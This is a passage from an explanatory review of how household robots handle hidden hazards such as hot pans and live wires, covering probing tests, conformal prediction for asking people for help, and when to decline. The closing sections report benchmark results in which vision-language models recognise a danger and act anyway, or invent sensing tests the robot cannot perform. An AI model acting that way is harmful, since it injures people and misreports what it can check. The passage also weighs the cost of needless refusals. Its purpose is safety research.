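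Optimistic planning is riskier when the robot can skip the test. In an example from Curtis and colleagues, picking up an object may break it, with a probability that depends on whether it is glass. A planner that assumes the best outcome has no reason to inspect the object first, but one that weighs the probabilities may do so. In their simulations, optimistic planning worked about as well as probabilistic planning for stacking objects, where the robot could recover from most failures. It did much worse in tasks with irreversible outcomes or many possible observations. When the robot had to hit a puck with unknown friction into a target area, probabilistic planning scored 0.52 and two optimistic methods scored 0.29 and 0.24.

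A person or a program also has to decide which facts are unknown. *Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model (VLM) to label each fact as true, false or unknown from the robot's images. The planner then has the robot gather information only where the goal requires it. In one simulated task, the robot had to weigh sealed boxes to find the empty ones. This system succeeded in seven of ten runs, while three VLM-based planners that didn't represent unknown facts never succeeded.

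Two features of the system would be dangerous around heat or voltage. First, if the VLM wrongly labels a pan as cool, the planner won't include a test. Designers should therefore rely on a suitable sensor, never a colour image, to establish that a pan is cool. Second, the system never changes a known fact back to unknown. A pan that was cool at noon would still count as cool after somebody lit the hob, unless the robot observed the change. Facts about heat and voltage therefore need an expiry time.

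### Tests that can do harm

Some tests can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. Tilting an opaque bottle shows whether it is full by spilling the contents, and holding a flame to a liquid shows whether it is flammable by igniting it. There is often a gentler test. The simulated robot in Yuan and Holladay compares a container's weight with the expected weight while lifting it, which would have answered the question about the rice without any tilting. The robot in *PhysCaP* also measures stiffness with an ordinary gripper.

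Gentle tests can still have side effects. Yuan and Holladay's real robot pushes an object to find out whether it moves, and backs off if the force exceeds 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. That limit is reasonable for a mug, but the same push could slosh hot oil out of a full pan.

*Active Visual Perception* (2025) recommends physical contact mainly when a robot can't get the evidence safely by moving its camera, and when the information justifies disturbing the scene. For the pan, this suggests that the robot should check the hob's record first, then use a thermal camera from a distance, then hold a sensor close to the metal, and touch it with a heat-resistant probe last. For a wire, the robot could look at the plug and the breaker, then hold a non-contact voltage detector near the insulation, and only then touch the conductor with a meter's insulated probes.

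A remote test shouldn't always come first, because it may be unlikely to settle the question. Suppose that looking costs c₁ and settles the question with probability q₁, while touching costs c₂ and settles it with probability q₂, independently of the first test. The costs include any expected harm. If the robot uses the other test only when the first is inconclusive, the average costs are

- look first: c₁ + (1 − q₁)c₂
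- touch first: c₂ + (1 − q₂)c₁.

Looking first has the lower average penalty when c₁/q₁ is less than c₂/q₂, where c is a test's penalty in time and expected damage, q is its chance of settling the question, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for looking and touching. Suppose a look has a penalty of 1 and settles the question 60% of the time. A touch has a penalty of 1 for time and a 2% chance of doing damage rated at 100, which makes 3 in total, and it settles the question 90% of the time. The average penalty is then 2.2 for looking first and 3.1 for touching first. If a look settled the question only 25% of the time, looking first would average 3.25, and the robot should touch first.

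A dangerous test can also prevent later tests by destroying the robot. Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *When Information is Worth the Risk*, simulated robots mapping hazards on a grid, where a robot had to enter a square to observe it and might not survive. Each run had 40 deployments:

| How the planner chose paths | Uncertainty removed | Robots lost to hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Most information, ignoring risk | 41.72 | 14.62 |
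| Information minus a penalty for risk | 38.90 | 8.00 |
| The same, with extra weight on small risks | 18.46 | 3.15 |
| At most a 35% chance of failure on any path | 8.18 | 1.27 |

The simple penalty cut losses to hazards by 45% and the information gained by only 7%, partly because a robot that survives can observe the rest of its path. Further caution sacrificed much more information, and under some of the strictest settings robots stopped exploring almost entirely. In a home, a failed test may injure a person or ruin the object instead of the robot, so the penalty should include those harms too.

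### Checks that fail together

Repeating a check helps most when the errors are independent. If three independent checks each miss 5% of hot pans, all three will miss only 0.0125% of them (0.05³). Three looks through one camera may still miss 5%, because a camera that misreads shiny steel once will probably misread it again.

Even a small shared weakness can account for nearly all the remaining risk. Suppose that 1% of hot pans defeat all three checks for the same reason, and that each check also misses 4% of the others independently. Together, the checks miss about 1% of hot pans, about 80 times as many as three fully independent checks with the same individual miss rates would. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) lists failures with a common cause among the reasons that engineers can't reduce safety at the Large Hadron Collider to a set of independent limits.

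In a kitchen where half the pans are hot, one clear reading from the example's sensor lowers p to 5.9%. A clear reading from a second, independent sensor of the same quality would lower it to 0.4%, below the 1.5% limit for acting normally, so the robot could hand over the pan. A second reading that would repeat any error in the first adds no information, so p stays at 5.9%, above the limit.

Separate sensors can also fail together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that software which combines sensor data often assumes that the sensors' faults are independent. A software fault can freeze or delay the data before they are combined, and a calibration fault can misalign the sensors' measurements while each sensor still appears to work normally. A kitchen robot with frozen data could be using images from before somebody lit the hob, and one with a calibration fault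 could assign the worktop's temperature to the pan.

AI models repeat their errors too. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, asked VLMs several times to find the objects in an image. Of the objects a model missed, 76% to 99% were missing from every repeated answer. In another test, the models had to click on a described item on a computer screen. Comparing GPT-6.1's answer with a second answer of its own exposed only 17% of its errors, while comparing it with Gemini 3.8's answer exposed 61%. The comparison with Gemini also flagged more answers, so the system could act on 86% of the items instead of 96%.

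Using different models reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. On 600 further screen items, three models from different companies missed 82, 80 and 88. If their errors had been independent, all three would have missed the same item only once or twice, but they did so 43 times. There is even more reason to expect three VLMs to fail together when they receive the same photograph of a pan, because none of them has any evidence of its temperature. A contact thermometer or a record of when the hob was last on would be a better second check, since neither depends on how the pan looks.

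### When to stop testing

The robot should stop testing when no result it could reasonably get would change its next action. Suppose that a trivet is available and the sensor flags a pan in the kitchen where one pan in ten is hot. The flag raises p to 34.5%. A clear reading from an independent second sensor would lower p only to 3.2%, which is still above the 1.5% limit, so the robot would use the trivet anyway. Two more clear readings would bring p below the limit, but on average they would cost more than the robot would save by not using the trivet, so it should stop testing after the first flag.

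Yuan and Holladay's system enforces a stricter version of this rule. Its "checked" fact prevents the planner from repeating a test after a negative result. That suits a locked drawer, but a hot pan cools, so the robot should be able to test it again, though only after enough time has passed for the result to change.

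## When should it ask a person?

Somebody in the house may know that the eggs came off the hob two minutes ago, even if the robot's sensors can't detect it. Comparing expected losses shows when it is worth interrupting them to ask, but the comparison needs a reasonable estimate of p. Robotics researchers have mostly used a different rule, which works even when a model's probabilities are wrong.

### KnowNo

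The rule comes from KnowNo, a system that Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) described in *Robots That Ask For Help*. It was the first to use conformal prediction to decide when a robot with a language model as its planner should ask for help. KnowNo works in four steps:

1. A language model receives a text description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next actions. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
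2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the system records the probability of each letter.
3. The system discards every option whose probability is below a threshold, which it has calculated from past cases.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks a person to choose between them.

The system compares letters because a model gives a long sentence a lower probability than a short one, even when the long one describes the better action.

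Ren and colleagues give the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when two bowls are on the counter, one plastic and one metal. Only the plastic one is safe, because the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. If both options remain after the third step, the robot asks which bowl the person means.

To set the threshold, a researcher collects past cases with known right answers. Each case gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a high score means that the model nearly ruled it out. With N past cases and a permitted error rate ε, the researcher sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

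(N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

With 99 past cases and a 10% error rate, the system uses the 90th smallest score, because 100 × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.82, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.66 and the metal bowl 0.27, the system keeps both, so the robot asks. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.85 and the metal bowl 0.10, the system keeps only the plastic bowl, and the robot puts it in the microwave.

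The method works because the new case is one more draw from the same source as the other 99. Its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the robot keeps the right option. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate. A worse model leads to more questions instead of more errors. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the share of cases needing help rose from 67% to 86%.

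The 90% is an average over all the sets of past cases a researcher might have collected, and an unlucky set gives a worse threshold. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a slightly stricter threshold, to be 99% sure that the threshold from their set would meet the target. Labelling the cases took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step ones. For the multi-step tasks, they scored each sequence by its worst step.

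They tested KnowNo on an arm that sorted toy food and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen:

| Task and method | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, never asks | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Kitchen, never asks | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |

KnowNo met its target for correct plans both times, though the kitchen robot failed to carry out some of them. The help rates are high partly because the researchers deliberately made the instructions ambiguous. A simpler rule, which adds options until their probabilities sum to a chosen total, needed help in 81% of kitchen trials to get the same share of correct plans.

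In this test, the model's text description includes the bowl's material, so that property isn't hidden. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes a complete description of the objects. KnowNo clarifies which bowl the person meant, but if the vision system reports an enamelled steel bowl as plastic, nothing prompts the planner to ask.

### When 90% right means missing every hot pan

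A robot can meet a target of being right 90% of the time and still hand over every hot pan. Suppose 2% of pans are hot, and the robot uses conformal prediction to choose between the labels "hot" and "cold". The images show nothing about temperature, so the model gives every pan a 3% chance of being hot. Each past pan's score is one minus the probability the model gave its true label. Of 99 past pans, 97 were cold and scored 0.03, and two were hot and scored 0.97. The 90th smallest score is 0.03, so the robot keeps only labels with a probability of at least 0.97. That leaves only "cold" for every pan, so the robot never asks a person, and it is right 98% of the time.

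Lowering the permitted error rate to 1% makes the robot ask about every pan. The 99th smallest score is 0.97, so neither label is ever ruled out. No setting makes the robot ask only about the hot pans, because the model can't distinguish them from the cold ones.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends separate calibration for decisions whose failures have different costs. For hazards, that means setting the threshold from hazardous cases alone. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) explain the procedure in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. A model gives each proposed action a danger score, and the researcher collects the scores of n past actions that were all hazardous. If δ is the permitted miss rate, the threshold is the score in position

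δ(n + 1), rounded down,

counting from the smallest. The robot stops any action that scores at or above it. A new hazard is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it falls below the threshold at most a fraction δ of the time. Luo (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, describes a warning system with the same aim, which limits the share of dangerous situations that occur without an alert.

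The position has to be at least 1, so n must be at least 1/δ − 1. If researchers find hot pans only by checking pans at random, they need far more pans than that:

| Permitted miss rate | Hazardous cases needed | Random pans needed if 2% are hot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 450 |
| 5% | 19 | 950 |
| 1% | 99 | 4,950 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 49,950 |

These are minimums. With only 99 hot pans and a 1% miss rate, the threshold is the lowest score among them, so one unusual pan determines how often the robot stops in every kitchen.

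Researchers could heat 99 pans on purpose instead of waiting to find them, but the guarantee holds only if the calibration hazards resemble those the robot will meet. A pan heated in a laboratory may sit on a glowing ring, while a pan that burns somebody at home may have been moved to a cold one. Staging other hazards may be dangerous, and Luo notes that data on unsafe situations can be very expensive to collect.

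Limiting missed hazards also doesn't limit unnecessary questions. If hot and cold pans look the same, their danger scores have the same distribution, so a threshold that lets through 1% of the hot pans lets through only about 1% of the cold ones. The robot would then ask a person about roughly 99% of all pans. Mootz and colleagues measure this problem by grouping similar situations and actions into cells. They define the *overlap* as the share of safe cases whose cell also contains a hazard. They prove that a filter that makes one decision per cell must stop at least that share of safe cases to stop every recorded hazard.

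The overlap depends on how much of the sensor data the model keeps. In a simulated navigation task, Mootz and colleagues got the lowest overlap, and the fewest refusals of safe actions, by training a separate part of the system only to recognise danger. But this training can't add information the sensor never recorded, which is why the camera-only robot in Kim and colleagues' rice experiment refused most harmless pours.

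### Asking for an answer or for a demonstration

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whichever action it chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, February 2026) drops this assumption. The robot in that paper may need a person to explain what they want, or to take over the controls because the robot can't do the task.

The robot's control policy first proposes ten possible movements. A world model predicts the result of each, and a VLM describes the results in words, such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole". A second VLM then gives a probability that each description matches the instruction, and another that none of them does. Conformal prediction removes the unlikely options, and the robot's next step depends on what is left:

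- If one movement is left, the robot carries it out.
- If several options are left, the robot asks a question and updates the instruction with the answer.
- If only "none of the above" is left, the robot asks the person to guide the arm, and it later learns from the correction.

Yuan and colleagues found that VLMs were overconfident when asked directly for these probabilities. If a person asks for a block to be put in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", a VLM tends to answer as if that person were right-handed. The researchers therefore had the VLM list the possible intentions, estimate how likely each one was, and evaluate the movements under each intention separately. If the VLM assigns 80% to right-handedness and 20% to left-handedness, and all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole, "none of the above" gets 20%. That is above a threshold of 18%, so the robot asks. Having the VLM reason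 step by step worked less well, and in some versions the robot asked nearly every time.

They calibrated the system with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, half of them ambiguous, and set a target of 85%. In one of the tests, a real arm had to put a cup in one of two bins, with 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions:

| Method | Clear: success | Ambiguous: success | Ambiguous: wrong action |
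|---|---|---|---|
| VLM without calibration | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Calibrated, with questions | 85% | 65% | 10% |
| The same, after learning from corrections | 90% | 80% | 20% |

Calibration reduced the wrong actions on ambiguous instructions from eight to two. After the robot learned from corrections, it no longer handed any of these tasks to the person. It succeeded more often but also made four wrong movements. With 20 trials, the difference between two and four could be chance. But if a wrong movement could burn someone, a designer would want to know whether the higher success rate came with more accidents.

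People also had to intervene less. Corrections took up 6% of the robot's steps in the cup task, compared with 10% when a person watched throughout and decided when to step in, and 16% when disagreement between several models triggered the request. These figures count a spoken question as a single step, which favors a robot that asks many questions.

Yuan and colleagues assume that the descriptions of the results are correct and complete. The description "The robot hands the pan to the person" is accurate whether the pan is hot or cold, so the system would ask about a hidden property only if the descriptions included it.

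### Learning from a mentor when mistakes are final

A robot that asks about every pan will avoid any burn that a knowledgeable person could have prevented, but it will never become more independent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines mathematically whether an agent can learn to ask less often without risking an irreparable mistake.

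In their model, the agent meets a long series of situations and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is the probability of getting through the whole series without one. The agent never observes these chances. It should do almost as well as the mentor by the end, and the share of situations in which it asks should fall towards zero.

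Their main assumption is *local generalization*, which means that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action a in situation x, and m(x) is the mentor's action there, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations and L is a constant.

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that the goal is impossible in general. In the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many narrow bands, and knowing the safe action in one band doesn't help the agent find it in another. An agent that seldom asks therefore has to guess in most bands. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, but the risks accumulate. A robot with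 a 0.1% chance of disaster in each of 10,000 movements has about a 0.005% chance of avoiding disaster.

The goal is achievable if the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. The agent then mostly follows a standard learning algorithm and sometimes asks the mentor at random to correct it. It also asks before taking an action if the mentor, when asked, has never chosen that action in a similar enough situation. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar situations keeps the risk from each mistake small.

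A sequel by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extends the result to agents that must also do their task well. The number of questions over T decisions grows roughly in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of features that describe a situation. With ten features and a million decisions, that comes to about 530,000 questions, ignoring constant factors. The rate would fall to one question in ten only after 10²² decisions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing data could reduce the number of questions considerably.

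Hidden properties also violate their assumption that the agent can observe the whole situation. A mentor who remembers that nobody has cooked that day might tell the robot to hand over a pan. If a pan that looks the same is hot the next day, the robot will treat it as familiar and won't ask. To notice the difference, it would need features such as the time since the hob was last on.

### People who don't know

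Most of these methods assume the person's answer is right, and Ren and colleagues leave human error to future work. But someone who wasn't in the kitchen may have no better evidence than the robot about whether a pan is hot.

A robot should check its own sensor records before it asks a person, because it sometimes has better evidence than the person does. Pathak and Krishna simulated an arm that dropped objects because its grip was too weak, the object was too heavy or the surface was too slippery. The best image-based classifier identified the cause about 55% of the time, while one that used the robot's force readings was right 99% of the time. They didn't test human observers, but a person watching the arm would also have had to judge by sight. When they gave six VLMs the force readings as ten lines of text, four did better than always guessing the most common cause, which none had managed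 from images.

Asking did help the models in that study. They identified the cause in 70% to 81% of the cases in which they asked, which is close to the simulated person's 80% reliability. An answer is limited by what the person knows, so the robot should update p after an answer just as it does after a sensor reading. Suppose half the pans in a kitchen are hot, and someone who misses one hot pan in twenty says a pan is cold. p is then still about 5%, which is high enough that the robot should use a trivet.

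People also differ in how much they help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* describes a tunnel-exploring robot that uses past interventions to learn when an operator's help is likely to be useful. A simple alternative is to send an alert whenever the robot has moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds, whoever is on duty. In tests with real users, the learned policy sent fewer unnecessary alerts and helped novices without making experts less effective.

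A designer would have to change how this method measures helpfulness before using it for hazards. The tunnel robot counts help as useful if the robot explores more ground afterwards, and a request that leads to no progress earns a penalty. Warnings like "Don't touch that wire" would count as useless by that standard, and the robot would learn to stop asking the people who give them.

### No answer, or too many questions

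The person may be out, asleep or on the phone, so a robot that asks about a pan needs a safe way to wait, such as leaving the pan where it is with the hob off. It also needs a time limit, after which it does something other than hand the pan over, because it should never treat silence as permission. A late answer can also be wrong if somebody has relit the hob since the robot asked.

A system with staff on call can still run out of available people. This happened with Waymo's driverless taxis on December 20, 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the outage affected up to 130,000 customers and that videos showed several of the cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

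Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains the delays. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and so many requests came at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and the policy had worked in smaller outages.

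A queue like this can grow very quickly. Suppose ten members of staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they handle 20 a minute between them. On a normal day they receive five a minute and nobody waits. If a power cut raises that to 40 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after 15 minutes a new request has 300 others ahead of it and must wait another 15 minutes. Staff could not have predicted this from the average number of requests per day, because a single cause made all the cars uncertain at once. Household robots that share a support line could have the same problem if a power cut erased their records of when each hob was last on.

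Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about outages, so that each one needs fewer confirmations. Telling the cars that the power is out across the district can replace thousands of separate questions. The company also paused the service during the outage and told its cars to pull over and park, which is a better way to wait than stopping in traffic.

Robots can also try to resolve some doubts among themselves. In the system from *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024), robots choose their actions in turn, and each has its own set of options it hasn't ruled out. If one robot is left with several, the team first tries choosing in a different order, and it asks a person only after a fixed number of attempts. The person can then see which robot needs help. Changing the order reduces questions about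 who should do what, but the robots don't learn from it whether a pan is hot.

Another way to keep a robot from asking people too many questions is to set a limit. *PACT* (2026) studies robots that assist the same person over time, and some of the methods it tests give the model the number of questions it has asked that day and the number it is allowed. A single limit for all questions could be dangerous if the robot reached it by asking how someone likes their coffee and then could not ask about a bare wire. Designers could apply the limit to questions about preferences, which the robot can guess and correct later, but not to questions about serious hazards.

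### What to put in the question

When a robot asks a person about a hazard, it should ask for something the person is in a position to know. *AmbiK* (2025), a collection of ambiguous kitchen tasks, pairs each task with a clarifying question and its answer. People can resolve its safety tasks from general knowledge of kitchen safety, such as what can go in a microwave. But to answer a question about a hidden property, such as whether a pan is hot, the person needs to know about that particular pan, and knowing that pans get hot doesn't help.

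"Is the pan safe?" is a poor question because the answer depends on the person's judgement. An experienced cook may say yes about a pan that would burn a child, and someone who has just walked in may guess. It would be better to ask, "I can't tell whether the steel pan on the back left ring is hot. Has anyone used that ring in the last half hour? If you're not sure, I'll leave the pan where it is."

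Here the robot identifies the pan and the hazard, and asks about an event the person may have seen. The time limit matters because "no" could otherwise mean "not since I came in". Saying what will happen if the person isn't sure makes it easier for them to admit that, and gives the robot a safe action if nobody replies.

A robot should name the hazard even when it is only asking what someone wants. If it is about to microwave someone's lunch and asks "The plastic bowl or the metal one?", the person may be thinking about the size of their lunch and choose the metal one. The robot should mention that metal can't go in the microwave, or leave out the metal bowl.

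The robot should also ask early enough for the answer to be useful. *AmbiK* includes a prompt for finding the step of a plan where the ambiguity begins, and a robot could ask just before that step. With the pan, that means asking before picking it up, because a robot that asks while holding a hot pan over someone's hands has already taken most of the risk.

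## When should it decline, and do current models do so?

Sometimes nobody can say whether the pan is hot, and the robot has to consider leaving the task undone. Declining has a cost of 20 in the pan example, so whether it is the best response depends on what else the robot can do:

| Available besides acting and declining | Decline when p is above |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| The sensor | 60% |
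| A person who knows the answer | 75% |
| A trivet | never |

If the robot has no other option, it compares an expected loss of 200p from handing over the pan with a loss of 20 from declining. If it has only the sensor, it can hand over the pans that pass and decline to hand over those the sensor flags, for an expected loss of 5 + 25p. The same estimate of p can therefore lead to different responses, depending on the options available. At p = 30%, a robot with no sensor should ask the cook if the cook is in the kitchen, and decline if only a visitor is there.

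### One step, the whole task or a whole category

A robot told to clear up after dinner can decline a single step, leaving the pan on the hob and washing everything else, or it can decline the whole task. Its designers can also rule out a category of objects in advance, so that it never touches a pan on a hob, whoever asks.

Declining only one step usually loses the least, provided the rest of the plan is safe without it. A robot that heats oil and then declines to move the pan leaves the kitchen more dangerous than if it had never started. So before it turns on the burner, the robot should check the plan for steps it may have to decline.

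A category rule doesn't require an estimate of the probability that an object is hazardous, and it works even if the model doesn't take heat into account. However, a robot can't follow a rule against touching hot pans if it can't tell which pans are hot, so the rule has to name something the robot can observe, such as any pan on a hob. Such a rule is wasteful when few of those pans are hot. If 2% are, the expected loss per pan is 4 for handing it over and 20 for declining, so the loss from following the rule is five times the loss from the burns it prevents.

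A category rule makes more sense for bare wires, because a mistake can kill and a household robot may have no suitable way to test them. One example is the US workplace rule that lets only qualified workers work on live conductors.

### Stopping is safe only if the fallback is safe

A robot that declines a task before starting leaves the kitchen as it was, but if it declines halfway through, it is already holding something, and freezing may be the worst thing it can do. For example, a pan held above a lit burner keeps getting hotter.

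| When the doubt arises | What freezing leads to | A safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Before touching the pan | The pan stays where it was | Turn off the burner and warn people |
| With the pan above a lit burner | The pan keeps heating | Move it to a trivet and turn off the burner |
| With the pan above someone's hands | The person may take hold of it | Draw it back, then set it on a trivet |
| While pouring hot oil | The oil keeps flowing | Tilt the pan upright, then set it down |

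When a robot stops because it can't tell whether a hazard is present, its fallback has to be safe either way. Setting a pan on a plastic board is safe only if the pan is cold. Dropping a wire is safe if it is dead, but a live one could land against a metal sink. A good fallback is therefore a form of protective handling, such as setting the pan on a trivet, and the robot could often have used the same protection to do the task.

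In Kim and colleagues' wax experiment, the camera-only filter's learned fallback usually left the pan on the heat. A robot should choose its fallback before it begins each step, and avoid any step it can't safely abandon. If it has to carry a pan of hot oil past a toddler and there is nowhere to put the pan down on the way, it should resolve any uncertainty before it lifts the pan.

Even a safe stop leaves the original hazard for somebody else. Suppose p is 50%, the robot declines without giving a reason, and one person in five then picks up the pan by its bare handle. The expected cost of declining is

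20 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 200 = 40,

twice the figure in the example. If a warning reduces one person in five to one in fifty, the cost falls to 22.

An explanation may also affect whether people keep trusting the robot. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, asked 54 people to rate a robot's responses to ten dangerous requests, such as lifting a crate above its rated capacity. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused out of concern for people's safety, and 6.20 when it refused and offered a safer alternative. The participants were mostly aged 18 to 24 and lived in Ukraine. They never rated a refusal that came without an explanation or alternative, so the study doesn't show how much either added. The danger was also obvious in every request, and people may be less forgiving of a refusal when the suspected hazard, such as a hot pan, turns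 out not to be there.

Kuzmenko and Shvai also trained simulated agents to respond to risky commands. When the agents could not ask for clarification or propose an alternative, the share of risky commands that ended in harm rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. Part of this increase follows from the simulation's design, in which each clarification halves the noise in the agent's estimate of the risk, whereas real questions don't always help that much.

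### Instructions that need a missing sense

Current models seldom decline unless they are told they may. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) built a test called RoboAbstention from 1,250 photographs and 6,069 instructions that a robot shouldn't carry out as they stand. Some instructions refer to objects that aren't there, some contradict themselves, and others are too vague to follow. A vision-language model plays the part of a robot with a camera and a gripper, and writes what it would do. Another model labels the reply as acting or abstaining. Its labels matched people's on 97.5% of 200 sampled replies.

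In 1,067 of the instructions, the robot needs a sense or an ability it lacks, for instance to find out whether an orange smells bad. The missing senses include temperature. These instructions are the closest to cases involving hidden properties, because the robot cannot get the answer from the photograph.

| Model | Abstained, all instructions | Abstained, missing sense or ability |
|---|---|---|
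| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% | 44.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8% | 7.2% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 16.5% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 8.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2% | 9.5% |

The six models averaged 17.9% on cases involving a missing sense or ability. Gemini Robotics ER, which Google designed as a planner for robots, did only slightly better.

A request for a frying pan is probably harder than these because it doesn't mention heat. If someone asks whether an orange smells bad, the model only has to recognize that the robot has no sense of smell. With the pan, the model also has to identify heat as a concern.

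When GPT-5.4 failed to abstain, it often invented a way to get the answer. Yeke and colleagues used a model to sort these failures into groups. In 188 cases GPT-5.4 proposed a physical test, such as squeezing an object to feel whether it was soft, although the robot had no sense of touch. In another 103 it proposed a longer procedure, such as carrying the object to an odour sensor, and in 88 it planned to inspect the object with senses the robot didn't have, such as hearing.

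A made-up test is more dangerous than a guess labelled as one if the rest of the system treats the test as real. A robot might touch a pan with a gripper that can't measure temperature, get no warning, and record the pan as cool. Designers can prevent this by having the software accept "is cool" only when it comes from a temperature sensor that has returned a reading.

Some of these plans would be sensible on a different robot, since many grippers can measure weight or stiffness. The scoring also counts it as acting when a model plans to check a cup's temperature and pick it up if it is cool, which would be the right response for a robot with a thermometer. The low scores therefore partly reflect models' poor understanding of which robot they are controlling. A designer can help by listing the sensors the robot has and the ones it lacks.

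More reasoning didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of all instructions with no reasoning and 9.8% at the highest reasoning setting. Yeke and colleagues suggest that longer deliberation helps a model devise workarounds. On instructions that need a missing sense or ability, abstention rose from 25.6% with no reasoning to 40.9% at the low setting, then fell to 24.7% at the highest.

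Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. The original prompt asked the model what it would do to complete the task and didn't mention declining. The researchers added a policy on when to abstain and a few worked examples, then tested two models on 1,000 of the instructions. Abstention rose from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics ER and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The models could evidently recognise most of these cases when the prompt included abstaining as an option.

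The improvement may be smaller in a real kitchen. The new prompt listed the test's own categories, including requests that depend on feeling temperature, and one of the examples was a request for a warm cup. The test also contained no instructions the robot should carry out, so a planner that declined everything would have scored 100%.

### Recognising a danger and going ahead

*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on dangers that a camera can see. Its benchmark, LBJ-Bench, has 91 dangerous scenes and 12 safe ones, all on a simulated kitchen table. In one dangerous scene, the robot is told to close a microwave while a cat sits in the path of the door. In another, it is told to put a box of tissues on a lit burner. None of the dangerous tasks can be completed safely, so the robot should decline all of them.

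A VLM controls the arm by choosing actions such as picking up, placing, moving or refusing. The model receives new images after each set of actions and has up to 20 turns. The simulator records harm as soon as the objects reach the dangerous arrangement, even if the model would have stopped afterwards. Chang and colleagues also showed each model the same scenes and instructions without giving it control of the arm, and asked whether following the instruction would pose a safety risk.

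| Model | Called the instruction risky | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 59.3% | 31.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 46.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77.7% | 10.6% | 54.2% |
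| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% |

Ten of the twelve models classified more than 87% of the dangerous instructions as risky, but only two refused in more than 70% of episodes. The three models missing from the table caused less harm mainly because they failed at 84% to 94% of the tasks. These figures come from reworded instructions, but the original wording gave almost the same rate of harm across the twelve models (37.5% of episodes, compared with 37.4% for the reworded version).

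The models had the same scene and instruction in both tests, so missing information can't explain the gap. One difference is that the question mentioned safety and the prompt for controlling the arm didn't. The models seem to have left the danger out of their plans.

The models' own notes point the same way. Chang and colleagues had each model write a short thought after choosing its actions, and used another model to sort the thoughts from 1,224 harmful episodes:

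| What the thoughts show | Share of harmful episodes |
|---|---|
| No mention of the victim, or of the hazard as a hazard | 48.7% |
| A correct mention, but no sign of seeing a danger | 26.2% |
| A danger seen, but the model went ahead | 16.3% |
| The victim or hazard misread | 8.7% |

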